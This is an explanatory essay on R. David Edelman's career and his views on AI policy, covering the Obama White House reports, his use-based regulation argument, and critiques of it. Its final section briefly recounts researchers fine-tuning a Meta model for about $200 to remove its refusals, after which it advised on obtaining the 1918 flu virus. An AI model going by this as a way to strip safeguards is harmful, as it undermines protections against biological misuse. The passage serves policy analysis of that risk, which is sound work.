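# R. David Edelman on AI policy, from the Obama White House to MIT

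## Edelman's career and the sources for his views

R. David Edelman is an American specialist in technology policy. He worked on cyber diplomacy at the State Department, spent six years in Barack Obama's White House, and since 2017 has held posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he studies the governance of artificial intelligence. He studied history at Yale, then earned a master's and a doctorate in international relations at Oxford.

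Edelman argues for use-based governance, which means regulating what AI is used for, such as lending, medicine or policing, rather than the technology itself. Agencies that already oversee sectors such as transport or consumer finance would do most of this work. Others instead propose a new AI regulator or omnibus legislation, a single law covering AI across all sectors. Use-based governance is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and so have no single use or sector.

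His older subject is conflict between states over computer networks. Much of the debate concerns cyber norms, which are shared expectations, often not legally binding, about what states may do to each other's networks. Competition with China also raises the issue of export controls, which are government limits on selling or transferring a technology abroad.

His record on AI is more limited than this range of subjects might suggest. How closely a document reflects his own opinion depends a good deal on the job he held when it appeared.

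### In government

Edelman started as a civil servant at the State Department, where he analysed Northeast Asian affairs, then moved to its Office of Cyber Affairs. There he developed diplomatic strategy and international legal doctrine on cyber issues and led negotiations on internet questions at the United Nations, according to the White House's *R. David Edelman*, an archived biography from the Obama years. The Brookings think tank's *R. David Edelman* adds that he helped found the office and later negotiated at the G-20 as well. Some of this work predates Obama. He served in the cyber office under Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's secretary of state, according to *R. David Edelman*, a page from the investment firm Anzu Partners, where he is a partner.

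In December 2010 Edelman joined the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy among the departments and prepares decisions for the president. He was its first director for international cyber policy. A director on the NSC staff typically runs one portfolio under a senior director, so the post was less senior than its title suggests, but the portfolio was new and he was unusually young to have it.

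In 2012 he moved offices to become senior adviser for internet, innovation and privacy, a post that spanned the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Economic Council (NEC). OSTP advises the president on science and technology, and it later led the White House's 2016 work on AI. The NEC, which Bill Clinton created by executive order in January 1993, coordinates economic policy. According to vLex's *National Economic Council*, its duties include checking that economic decisions and programmes match the president's stated goals.

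Edelman's last government post, which he held until January 2017, was special assistant to the president for economic and technology policy at the NEC. Some published accounts date his start to October 2013 and others to 2014, and the archived White House biography gives no start date for the promotion. This small discrepancy leaves his exact rank uncertain for part of the period before the White House published its big-data report in May 2014.

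According to his White House biography, he led policy on the digital economy, covering online privacy, high-tech patents and copyright, technology trade, internet governance, and broadband access and competition. The list omits AI, but this is weak evidence about his work in 2016, because the biography is undated and may well predate that year's AI work. Still, it is the nearest thing to a contemporary job description, and it does not support the later biographies that count AI among his subjects in government. Brookings lists AI among the policies he advanced. The Anzu Partners biography is more specific, and perhaps more believable for that reason. It describes him as advising the president on emerging technologies "such as big data, drones, and autonomous vehicles".

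He also worked on security policy. According to *R. David Edelman*, a page from MIT Seminar XXI, an MIT programme on national security, he represented both the NEC and OSTP at the NSC Deputies Committee, where the second-ranking officials of the departments work through security questions before these reach the cabinet. Having sat in meetings on both consumer regulation and conflict between states helps to explain why his later writing moves so easily between them.

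Nearly all of this comes from short biographies that are not independent of one another. The ones that MIT Technology Review's *R. David Edelman* and Moody's supplied for events in 2025 and 2026 share whole sentences, presumably because both derive from a version that Edelman or his office wrote. Brookings calls him the youngest director in the NSC's sixty-year history, but MIT Technology Review gives the figure as seventy years. MIT Technology Review also links his State Department Superior Honor Award to the United Nations negotiations, whereas Anzu Partners links it to intelligence matters. The archived White House page confirms his main posts, but the shared text and the discrepancies are reasons to discount the biographies' adjectives and to be careful with larger claims, such as Anzu's that he was "chief architect" of ConnectED, a $10 billion programme to bring broadband into American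 classrooms.

### MIT and the TENS project

MIT announced in March 2017 that Edelman would direct a new Project on Technology, the Economy, and National Security (TENS). His appointments there had begun in February, according to Thayer Ventures Acquisition Corporation II's *Prospectus*, a May 2025 securities filing that gives more exact dates than most of his biographies.

TENS is part of the Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI), MIT's programme on technology policy, which belongs to the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Edelman holds a second appointment at MIT's Center for International Studies, a social-science centre that runs the university's Security Studies Program. The double appointment was meant to connect engineers with scholars of international politics. Richard Samuels, the centre's director, spoke of a "critical bridge" between the two in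 the centre's *Technology and national security expert, David Edelman, joins MIT* (2017).

AI was initially only part of the plan for TENS. MIT CSAIL's launch notice, *Former White House adviser to lead new cybersecurity project at MIT*, describes TENS as a project on cybersecurity and the economy. It was to build on MIT's work in international cybersecurity, privacy and surveillance, AI, and autonomous vehicles through regular seminars, publications and a community of experts in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Daniel Weitzner, IPRI's founding director, said the wider initiative aimed to develop "technically-grounded" policy options for governments. He expected Edelman's time in government to help set new research agendas.

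It is hard to establish what TENS produced. Later biographies of Edelman from MIT, Brookings and MIT Technology Review mention no paper, seminar series or course under the project's name. The activities they list are outside the project. He leads IPRI's research on AI policy, was lead organiser of the annual MIT AI Policy Congress, has taught in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, and has led a session of Seminar XXI. Anzu Partners mentions an interdisciplinary team of researchers, students and policymakers, but nothing the team wrote. TENS may have held seminars that left few records, and as a small project it could easily have published under its parent's name. But his directorship alone is poor evidence that his opinions are based on a body of AI research.

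It is also unclear whether he still runs the project. MIT Technology Review and Moody's both introduced him as its director, and MIT ILP's *R David Edelman*, an entry in the university's directory for corporate partners, gives him the same title. Brookings and the Thayer prospectus call him IPRI Distinguished Fellow and omit TENS. Seminar XXI calls him IPRI's director of public policy. An unsigned profile page, also titled *R. David Edelman*, dates the TENS directorship from 2017 to 2022 in its list of posts, but calls him a director of the project in its opening paragraph. The 2022 end date seems more plausible, because it coincides with a move into industry. MIT Technology Review's introduction also omits his 2024 book and his Brookings fellowship, which suggests that the organisers reused an old text.

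Edelman is also a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, in the John L. Thornton China Center, which is part of the Foreign Policy programme. The projects Brookings lists for him include the role of AI and digital supply chains in US-China relations, restraint in cyber conflict, global data flows, and the governance of AI at home and abroad.

### Business and non-profit interests

Edelman moved into industry by joining TAE Technologies, a fusion energy company founded in 1998. TAE's *Leadership* page, as of October 2025, lists him as Chief Policy & Global Affairs Officer, in charge of the teams for government business, public trust and international relations. TAE says he had long advised the company and joined it after five years of teaching and research at MIT, which would put the appointment in about 2022. It is uncertain whether he still holds the post at the end of 2026.

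Whether Edelman remains at TAE has mattered more since December 2025, when TAE agreed to merge with Trump Media & Technology Group, which operates the social media platform Truth Social. Trump Media's shareholders vote on the deal on 14 December 2026. Trump Media & Technology Group (2026) expects its own shareholders and TAE's to own about half each of the combined company. If Edelman is still at TAE, readers of his writing on the Trump administration's technology policy would want to know.

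Edelman's Brookings biography, written shortly before his book came out in May 2024, refers only to work at "leading companies in the AI, robotics, and clean energy sectors", and the list of affiliations below it omits TAE. Yet a post by TAE Technologies (2024) that March had called him the company's policy chief. The post was about a lunch in Washington on advances in fusion, which Edelman hosted with the Japanese embassy and the Institute for Education, a non-profit that he now leads as president. His corporate and non-profit roles evidently overlap.

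Brookings lists Edelman as a board member of the Fusion Industry Association. The association represents private fusion companies and said, when it incorporated as an independent body, that it promotes policy and regulation to speed fusion to market (Fusion Industry Association, 2021). TAE's chief executive sat on its first independent board.

Since March 2017, the month MIT announced TENS, Edelman has also been a venture partner at Anzu Partners, which invests in industrial and life-science technology. He is a partner in Catalyst•Wayfare, apparently the advisory firm that Brookings says he founded to help technology companies and their executives deal with geopolitics and cybersecurity risks. His recent company boards include Electric Power Engineers, Zeteo Technologies and Partium, whose product identifies industrial and retail parts. In May 2025 he became a director of Thayer Ventures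 Acquisition Corporation II, a blank-check company, which is a shell that raises money from the public ($175 million in this case) before looking for a business to merge with. Brookings lists one other non-profit board, that of the Freedom Forum, a foundation that promotes First Amendment freedoms.

Most of the interests he discloses are in energy and industrial technology, and they give him no obvious stake in which AI rules are adopted. But Brookings and TAE also mention AI companies without naming them. TAE says he shaped public trust and safety work at AI and robotics start-ups. Without the names, outsiders cannot judge whether any of his proposals would have helped an employer.

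Edelman's business interests may also have influenced his views. He has spent much of his career since 2017 helping young technology firms deal with governments, and such firms often prefer familiar regulators to a new one with broad powers. His preference for existing agencies suits them, but they may not be its source. If he already held this view as an official, before he joined any of these companies, his business interests explain little of it. The documents from his White House years therefore deserve a close look, even though they are the hardest to attribute to him.

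### What can count as evidence of his views

It is hard to tell which views in those documents are Edelman's own. Officials from several offices draft a White House report, others negotiate the wording, and the administration publishes the result as its own. The 2014 and 2016 reports on big data and AI are therefore good evidence of what the Obama administration thought. Anzu Partners says that Edelman led or co-authored more than a dozen proposals, strategies, executive orders and presidential reports, including the big-data report. Even if that is right, co-authorship would not show which sentences he wrote, or which he accepted because a colleague insisted. A passage in an official report can show a position that he worked with and perhaps defended, but treating it as his personal opinion requires more evidence, ideally a later statement in his own name that makes the same point.

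Edelman's signed articles and recorded remarks, such as an opinion piece for the *Washington Post* or a talk at a conference he organised, contain his own arguments. They are usually brief and address a dispute current at the time, so they may leave out objections he had considered and exceptions he would allow. All of his statements since March 2017 also date from years when he had business interests, while any speech he gave as an official would have had to stay within the administration's line.

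In his Oxford doctorate and his 2024 book, *Rethinking Cyber Warfare*, Edelman examines what might restrain states from attacking one another's computer networks. He develops his argument and answers other scholars at a length that an opinion piece doesn't allow. Only a limited part of this work carries over to AI. A reader who applies his account of restraint between states to military AI may be drawing a sensible inference, but it is the reader's own unless Edelman draws it himself.

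## What the White House reports of 2014 and 2016 said, and his part in them

The Obama White House published three reports that bear on Edelman's views about AI. The first, in May 2014, was on big data, and the others, in October and December 2016, were on AI policy and on AI and jobs. Only the first names him. The appendix to the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014) lists four "principal staff authors", Nicole Wong (then deputy US chief technology officer), Edelman, Christopher Kirchhoff and Kristina Costa, so the biographies that call him a co-author are correct. According to a Worth magazine profile written while he was still in office, he went on to lead White House efforts to carry out the report's recommendations. The appendix does not show who wrote which chapters. The four were writing for a group of senior officials under John Podesta, the president's counselor.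 Those officials, including the NEC's director, Jeffrey Zients, signed the report.

The evidence of Edelman's involvement in 2016 is much weaker. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016) came from a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The subcommittee's officers were Ed Felten, another deputy chief technology officer; Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology; and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at OSTP. The NEC was one of seven White House offices with a seat. It co-hosted two of the five public workshops that preceded the report, one in Seattle on law and governance and one in New York on social and economic effects. Both subjects were close to Edelman's job and he may well have helped to organise the workshops, but the report does not name the NEC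 staff involved.

The December report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), credits a team from five offices, including the NEC, but names none of the team's members. Zients signed the opening letter with four other senior officials. Edelman worked under Zients at the time, so the absence of his name is weak evidence about whether he contributed to the report.

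First-hand accounts do not describe Edelman's part in the 2016 reports. Lyons discussed the December report in a Nextgov interview, *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About*, which introduces her as the report's co-author. She said officials had left the 2016 workshops wanting more work on automation and labour, and meant the report as a "layup" for the next administration. She did not mention Edelman. His own recollection, in a January 2020 *Washington Post* article that CSAIL republished (MIT CSAIL's *WaPo op-ed*), concerns 2014. He wrote that "White House colleagues and I" tried that year to work out how AI would change dozens of policy areas.

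Later biographies suggest the same. Calvin University's biography for his January 2018 lecture there credits him with the big-data report but mentions neither AI report, though both were little more than a year old and would have suited a speaker billed as an expert on AI. His speakers' agency, the Leigh Bureau, says he co-authored the country's "first Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Strategy" in 2014, which is apparently a grander title for the big-data report. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014) describes the review as a "scoping exercise" that did not aim at a comprehensive policy. It seems safest to credit him with helping to write the 2014 report, but to attribute the 2016 reports only to the administration he served.

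### Big data and the turn towards uses

Obama ordered the big-data review in January 2014, in a speech about reforming electronic surveillance, and gave Podesta ninety days. "Big data" meant datasets too large, varied or fast-moving for traditional analysis. The review covered some techniques that people would now call AI, including "learning algorithms" that change the weight of each variable as new data arrive.

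American privacy practice had relied since the 1970s on notice and consent, in which a company tells people what it will collect and they agree. The Executive Office of the President thought this was failing. Household sensors and data brokers gather information about people who have no dealings with the collector. Companies find uses for data that nobody foresaw when people consented, and analysts can often identify people in supposedly anonymous records by combining datasets.

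The report's alternative was a "responsible use framework", which would hold companies accountable for what they do with data, whatever the customer agreed to at the start. For example, a shop's data about its customers could not be used in a hiring decision. Digital tags could travel with the data and record which uses the person had allowed. Edelman and his colleagues described the framework as a shift that scholars and technologists were already debating, and cited an article by Craig Mundie of Microsoft, so the idea had at least some support in the industry.

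The chapters on discrimination also focused on how information was used. They treated using it to decide who gets a job, a home or a loan as far more serious than using it to sort people for advertising. They also showed that harm could occur without bad intent. Boston's phone app Street Bump detected potholes from the jolts that drivers' phones recorded. Before the launch, its developers realised that poor and elderly residents were less likely to own smartphones, so the app would send repair crews to richer neighbourhoods. They gave it first to city road inspectors, who cover every district. E-Verify, a federal system for checking whether new employees may legally work, had a similar problem on a larger scale. A 2009 evaluation found that it wrongly failed to confirm 0.3 percent of citizens at the first attempt, but 2.1 percent of non-citizens.

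Under the proposed remedy, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would acquire the technical expertise to detect discrimination by algorithms, then plan how to investigate violations of the laws they already enforced.

In his 2020 article, Edelman drew the lesson that there is "no one-size-fits all approach". That is a fair summary of the 2014 report's chapters on use and discrimination, and because he signed the report, those chapters can count as evidence of his own views. His signature also shows that he was working with these ideas three years before he joined MIT or Anzu Partners, which weakens the suspicion that his business interests produced them. But the report also called for general laws, which his summary leaves out. These included a consumer privacy bill and a single national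 standard for reporting data breaches, to replace 47 state laws.

### Cars, drones and weapons in the October 2016 report

Two years later the National Science and Technology Council considered what a regulator should do when a product it already oversees starts to include AI. The regulator should first work out which risks the AI adds and which it reduces. A self-driving car, for example, may misread an unusual junction, but it removes the risk of drunk driving. The regulator should then check whether existing rules deal adequately with the risks, and adapt them if they do not. If the changes would make compliance more expensive or delay useful products, it should look for ways to reduce the expense or delay without making anyone less safe or the market less fair.

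The council had some support for starting from existing rules. OSTP had received 161 responses to a public request for information, and most respondents opposed broad regulation of AI research or practice at that time. The responses are a poor guide to wider opinion, since people choose whether to answer such requests and often do so because they have a stake in the outcome. The council also attached the condition that agencies have senior technical experts of their own, which would be demanding in practice.

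Its worked example was the Department of Transportation, where one agency regulates cars and another regulates aircraft, including drones. American roads saw about one death for every 100 million miles driven, a record that is hard for a machine to match and hard to test against. After n miles without a fatal crash, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A fleet of automated cars would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

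Much of the danger comes from rare situations, such as having to cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash. A machine-learning system is more likely to handle these correctly if its training data include similar cases. Airlines already shared incident reports with one another, but carmakers had no comparable system. The council recommended that the department work with industry to share more safety data.

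The Federal Aviation Administration wrote a binding rule, in force from August 2016, that allowed widespread non-recreational flights by drones under 55 pounds. Operators needed a licence and had to fly by day, below 400 feet, within sight and away from people. The agency planned to relax these limits as flight data accumulated. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration relied more on guidance. Its policy for automated cars contained a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers, a model policy for the states, and an account of how the agency could use its existing powers. The policy also discussed new powers the agency might seek, which suggests that officials doubted whether the existing ones would be enough even for cars.

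But cars and drones are easy cases for this method, because each is a physical product with an established regulator. The council told policymakers to start from existing rules if a risk "falls within the bounds of an existing regulatory regime", but gave no procedure for a risk that falls outside. Most AI systems in 2016 did one job, so the omission mattered little then, but it matters a great deal for general-purpose models, whose uses fall under different agencies or under none.

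On weapons, too, the council started from existing law. The American position was that autonomous weapons, like any others, must comply with the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Under a 2012 Pentagon directive, weapons that select and attack targets on their own needed approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces could field them. The directive neither banned nor encouraged such weapons. Some other governments wanted to discuss "meaningful human control" over decisions to kill, but the council objected that nobody had defined the term. It recommended that the government finish a single policy on autonomous weapons for all departments.

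### Forecasts of general AI

In the letter that opens the October report, John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, call it "very unlikely" that machines will match human intelligence across the board within 20 years. They also signed the December letter, where the same sentence has "unlikely", and neither report explains the change.

The forecast fits badly with evidence in the October report. The National Science and Technology Council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought that general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Anyone who believed that could hardly call it very unlikely by 2036, unless they expected nearly all of the progress to come in the last four years. The council discounted such predictions because the field had a poor record. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people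 at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI within the next 20 years. This record is a good reason to be very uncertain about when general AI will arrive, but not to be confident that it will arrive late.

After ten years, the forecast looks wrong, although it runs until 2036. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR, November 2026) tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the trend does not establish human-level ability at everything. "Q3.5 Timelines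 Update" (AI Futures Project, November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, which is a narrow basis for such a large claim. But even if that prediction is several years too early, "very unlikely" by 2036 would be hard to defend.

Researchers at the 2016 workshops had also suggested signs that general AI might be getting close: a single method that could handle work that had previously needed several, and progress in transfer learning, where a model applies what it learned from one task to others. Their example was a system that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Large language models now do all of these things. The researchers' other example, a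 robot that cleans a house as well as a person does, tests both dexterity and intelligence.

The council argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. It said officials should deal with current problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on the long-term ones. This is reasonable if general AI is decades away, because work on today's systems builds expertise and there is time to change course. It is much less convincing if general AI is a few years away, because the research may not finish in time. A government that took the danger seriously would also want some control over the most capable models before their release, which better privacy enforcement does not provide.

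The council's advice on monitoring has held up better. The council wanted companies to tell the government when an important milestone was near, and warned that competition could make laboratories more secretive.

No evidence connects Edelman with the forecast. In his 2020 article, he does not predict when general AI might arrive, but he describes machine learning as "upgrades to existing math and code," which suggests that he shared the council's outlook.

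### Jobs, retraining and basic income

According to the Executive Office of the President, researchers' estimates of the share of jobs threatened by automation over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent. Much of the difference arose because Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who produced the higher figure, rated whole occupations, whereas the OECD study that produced the lower one looked at the separate tasks within each job. If a machine can do half of a bookkeeper's tasks, the bookkeeper may keep the job and do more of the other half.

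The December report noted that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, and that other businesses create slightly more. That is a loss of roughly 24 percent a year, whereas automation would remove less than 5 percent a year even if the highest estimate came true in full within ten years. But workers whose occupation disappears can't look for similar work elsewhere, as a cook can when a restaurant closes. Officials accepted that a lot would depend on how fast and how concentrated the losses were.

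They expected the losses to fall mainly on lower-paid and less-educated workers, holding down their wages and increasing inequality. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, factories replaced skilled artisans with machines and less-skilled labour; computers later favoured people who did abstract and creative work. The report assumed that AI would continue the more recent pattern in the near term, though it also considered a future in which a few dominant firms took most of the gains.

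It proposed three strategies:

1. Invest in AI, through research funding, a larger and more diverse technical workforce, and competition policy.
2. Educate and train people for new jobs, from early schooling to retraining in mid-career.
3. Support workers through the change, with stronger unemployment insurance, wage insurance, and more bargaining power.

Officials conceded that most of this would be worth doing without AI. The investment strategy reflected a worry that there was too little AI. Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and signed the report, had said in July 2016 that his biggest concern about AI was not having enough of it. There is far more of it now, but in "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), Furman still calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

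Edelman gave his own answers in a *Washington Post* interview in March 2017, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *What former Obama technology adviser says about on robots, jobs and cyberwarfare*. He was more concrete about retraining than the summary of the December report. He praised TechHire, an Obama programme that prepared people without a four-year degree for technical jobs, such as maintaining hotel Wi-Fi or administering a personnel database. He said it needed a community college or similar school, employers who would specify their vacancies and the certificates they wanted, and a city government willing to take part. He thought the stigma attached to skipping university made labour shortages worse. He also admitted that he had no answer for people who could not easily move or change occupation, and that teaching everyone to code would not work.

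The interviewer asked whether the United States might one day have an "Automation Adjustment Assistance" programme, modelled on the existing scheme that retrains workers who lose their jobs to trade. Edelman could see it happening, but he did not say who would qualify or what it would pay. He was less enthusiastic about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. He said that most American social programmes help people who need support, and that supporters of a basic income had not adequately answered economists who objected to paying everyone else. He was still glad that Silicon Valley was thinking about the social effects of its products. In her Nextgov interview, Lyons was somewhat more open to a basic income. She pointed to Finland's new experiment and thought such policies needed pilots before wide adoption, though she doubted Finnish results would carry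 over to the United States.

By 2026 the clearest signs of trouble were among young people starting out in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." that employment was 19 percent lower among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs than among their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026) found in "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

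These comparisons cannot easily separate the effects of AI from those of other shocks that hit the same occupations. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI ("StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline", Head Topics, November 2026).

The December report was right that the economy could absorb AI without mass unemployment, at least in its first decade. But it may have misidentified the workers most at risk, since age and occupation stand out in these studies more than low pay or little schooling. The evidence also raises problems for Edelman's answers. Back-end software support, one of his two examples of better-paid technical work that needs no four-year degree, is now much closer to what AI can do. A programme modelled on trade assistance would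 help people who had lost a job to automation, but if AI is part of the reason for the fall in French hiring, some of the people it harms will never have been hired and would not qualify.

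## His case for regulating the uses of AI through existing law

Edelman argued for use-based governance of AI in a January 2020 *Washington Post* article. He described AI as a tool whose benefits and harms depend on how people use it, and concluded that new rules should build on the law that already covers each use. He had come close to this position a year earlier, at a conference he organised at MIT.

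### The MIT AI Policy Congress

IPRI and the Quest for Intelligence, an MIT programme of AI research, held the first MIT AI Policy Congress on 15 January 2019. The 25 speakers included two former White House chiefs of staff and several former cabinet secretaries, according to MIT News' *AI, the law, and our future*. Transport, labour, healthcare, criminal justice and national security each had a panel, and two more panels covered international perspectives and the general governance of AI. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Congress*, Edelman outlined the agenda and told the audience that no single group could carry it out. Developers had to design trustworthy systems, officials needed sound technical advice, and campaigners had to keep checking whether the results met public expectations.

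Some of the speakers gave good examples for the argument he made later. One worry was that health insurers would use AI to predict who would fall ill and then refuse to cover them. Jason Furman thought the best remedy was not AI policy but a law against refusing people because of pre-existing conditions, such as the Affordable Care Act. That rule works equally well whether the insurer uses a neural network or a questionnaire. The transport panel discussed cars that hand control back to the driver in difficult situations. Studies at the time suggested that drivers took about nine seconds to take over. A road safety agency can base a rule on that figure, but a general law on AI would be unlikely to mention it.

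The conference ran alongside a two-day meeting of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that was drafting AI recommendations for 36 countries. OECD delegates spent half a day training and testing a neural network under Hal Abelson, an MIT computer scientist. The OECD's expert group, formed in May 2018, presented its draft principles. Governments adopted the final version in May 2019, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Six countries outside the OECD also signed the principles, which are not legally binding. Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, called them "a historic step", according to the Disruptive Competition Project. The meeting at MIT may have helped the drafters, but there is no evidence that Edelman influenced their text.

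In his closing remarks, Edelman said that policymakers were dealing with "very different bodies of law" and should ask how meaningful general regulations would be across medicine, criminal justice and transport. He then wondered whether "AI governance" was the right frame, because all governance might soon involve AI in some way. This doubt became a recommendation in the 2020 article.

### A tool with many uses

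In the MIT CSAIL copy of the article, Edelman complains that some leaders talk about AI as if it were the discovery of fire. He thinks this attitude could deprive society of the benefits of AI and still fail to prevent the harms.

Edelman warned of endless unfair loan refusals, wrongful arrests based on bad facial recognition, and traffic crashes caused by faulty calculations. AI systems were already helping to set criminal sentences and distribute welfare, and research at MIT had shown how unreliable such systems could be. Researchers had tricked widely used vision software into classifying a turtle as a rifle, and had found that another system performed poorly on dark-skinned and female faces.

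His lending example shows how one technique might need different rules in different settings. He thought the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could approve an alternative lending scheme that gives borrowers a "second look", but forbid lenders to use the same system to deny ordinary mortgages. He does not explain why, but presumably it is because the errors have different consequences. A mistaken refusal can keep a family from buying a home if the system makes the first decision, but leaves applicants no worse off if it only reconsiders people whom a lender would otherwise reject. A mistaken approval on the second look can still leave someone with a debt they can't repay.

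His housing example comes from 2019, when the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed new rules on policies that disadvantage a protected group without anyone intending it. Edelman said the rules would have let real estate developers sidestep fair housing law by using even primitive AI. It seems right that a way of screening tenants that is illegal for a clerk should not become legal when software does it, but existing law protects people only if agencies enforce it. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against this kind of unintentional discrimination. Edelman's approach does not protect against such an order, though a new AI regulator under the same president might have done no better.

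The third example is the general right to a human-readable reason for any decision an AI system makes, which many people think European privacy law gives. Edelman asks the reader to imagine a system that diagnoses cancer accurately from very complex patterns in medical records but cannot show how it reached its conclusion. He thinks the system should be lawful if it is safe and effective, and points out that scientists still do not fully understand how Tylenol relieves pain. But he says we probably need to understand every decision an aircraft autopilot makes.

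He gives little reason for treating the two cases differently. One possibility is that doctors can check a diagnosis with a biopsy before acting on it, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to question an autopilot. Crash investigators also need to know why a system failed to prevent the next accident. But accuracy can replace explanation in medicine only if someone has measured it properly, and a system that works well for one group of patients may fail for another. Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist who uses machine learning to detect breast cancer, had asked at the 2019 conference for more data and for testing across populations. So Edelman's approach would need a medical regulator with the staff to judge such tests.

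He concludes from these cases that a uniform policy on AI makes no more sense than a national policy on the programming language C++. He disliked the single AI law that Ursula von der Leyen, the new president of the European Commission, had promised to pursue in her first 100 days. A "savvy" European Parliament, he wrote, might instead present her with 20 or 30 bills, each covering one part of the economy and based on existing law. He has the procedure backwards, since normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation. His proposal also leaves open who would keep 30 laws consistent or notice a harm that none of them covered.

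Many others held the same general view. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* in Issues in Science and Technology, a Stanford study panel concluded that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided", partly because AI "isn't any one thing". Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* compares regulating AI to regulating the wind, when the sensible course is to make houses stormproof. Edelman mostly added worked examples, which make his position easier to test.

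Every harm he mentions in the article was already happening or clearly imminent. He had taken a similar tone about AI and jobs as an official, when he said the revolution "may be less exotic than we envisioned", according to Inverse's *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America*. The 2020 article does not discuss existential risk or the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems. But it is a short piece about guidance to ordinary regulators, so the omission does not show that he dismissed these dangers then, or what he thinks of them in 2026.

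### The Trump administration's guidance

Edelman was responding to guidance that the White House's budget office released on 7 January 2020. The White House's *AI That Reflects American Values* (2020) described it as proposed principles for regulating AI in the private sector. The guidance was part of the American AI Initiative, the national strategy that Trump launched by executive order in February 2019 (text in Kahn 2019, *Document*).

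Edelman welcomed the guidance because it set out procedures for government, while many other documents offered ethical aspirations. More than 30 sets of AI principles already existed, and he wanted governments to turn them into concrete advice about uses. He thought the most important part was the requirement that agencies identify the risks of AI systems and guard against them. He also approved of its warning to agencies not to discard long-standing regulatory principles, since many applications of AI raise no new issues.

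Knight (2020), in *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI*, was less impressed. He said the principles called for as little government interference as possible, with only broad guidance to agencies, and thought they might deter regulation when many people believed more was necessary. Edelman's reading was generous because, although a procedure for weighing risks can lead to better rules, an administration that dislikes regulation can also use it to avoid writing any.

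His main criticism was that the guidance left out the government's own use of AI. He thought this could reduce public trust in the technology, while San Francisco and Portland, Oregon, were moving to ban government use of facial recognition. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) made the same criticism six weeks later in *What To Do About Artificially Intelligent Government*, and they too welcomed the rest of the administration's effort. The criticism was fair, and the administration addressed part of it in December 2020, when Trump signed a separate order on how federal agencies should use AI.

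There is no obvious record of Edelman commenting on the 2019 order itself or on AI policy in Trump's second term. His verdict on the 2020 guidance should not be taken as his view of either.

### Models without a particular use

A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, suggest a diagnosis and write software. An older paper from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, assumed that AI could work only in "well-specified problem domains". Rules for each use would better suit AI with that limit.

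Existing law still covers much of this. If a bank uses a general-purpose model to assess loans, lending law applies to the bank. But a bad decision may come from a fault in the model, and a banking regulator may have no authority over the company that trained it. If hospitals and employers use the same model, several agencies may each find the same fault, and none may be able to make the developer fix it.

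Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, want governments to regulate the technology itself, including research and development. They point out that models learn skills during training that nobody programmed into them, and that what the models can do sometimes surprises their developers. This weakens the comparison with C++, because a programming language does not acquire abilities. Models are also opaque, easy to copy, and increasingly able to plan and act without supervision.

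Their opening example is an experiment by MIT researchers with a Meta language model that refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and his co-authors accept that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. Even so, a rule about uses would apply to the person seeking the virus, who already intends to break the law, whereas a rule about the model could require the developer to make the safeguards harder to remove or to reconsider releasing the model.

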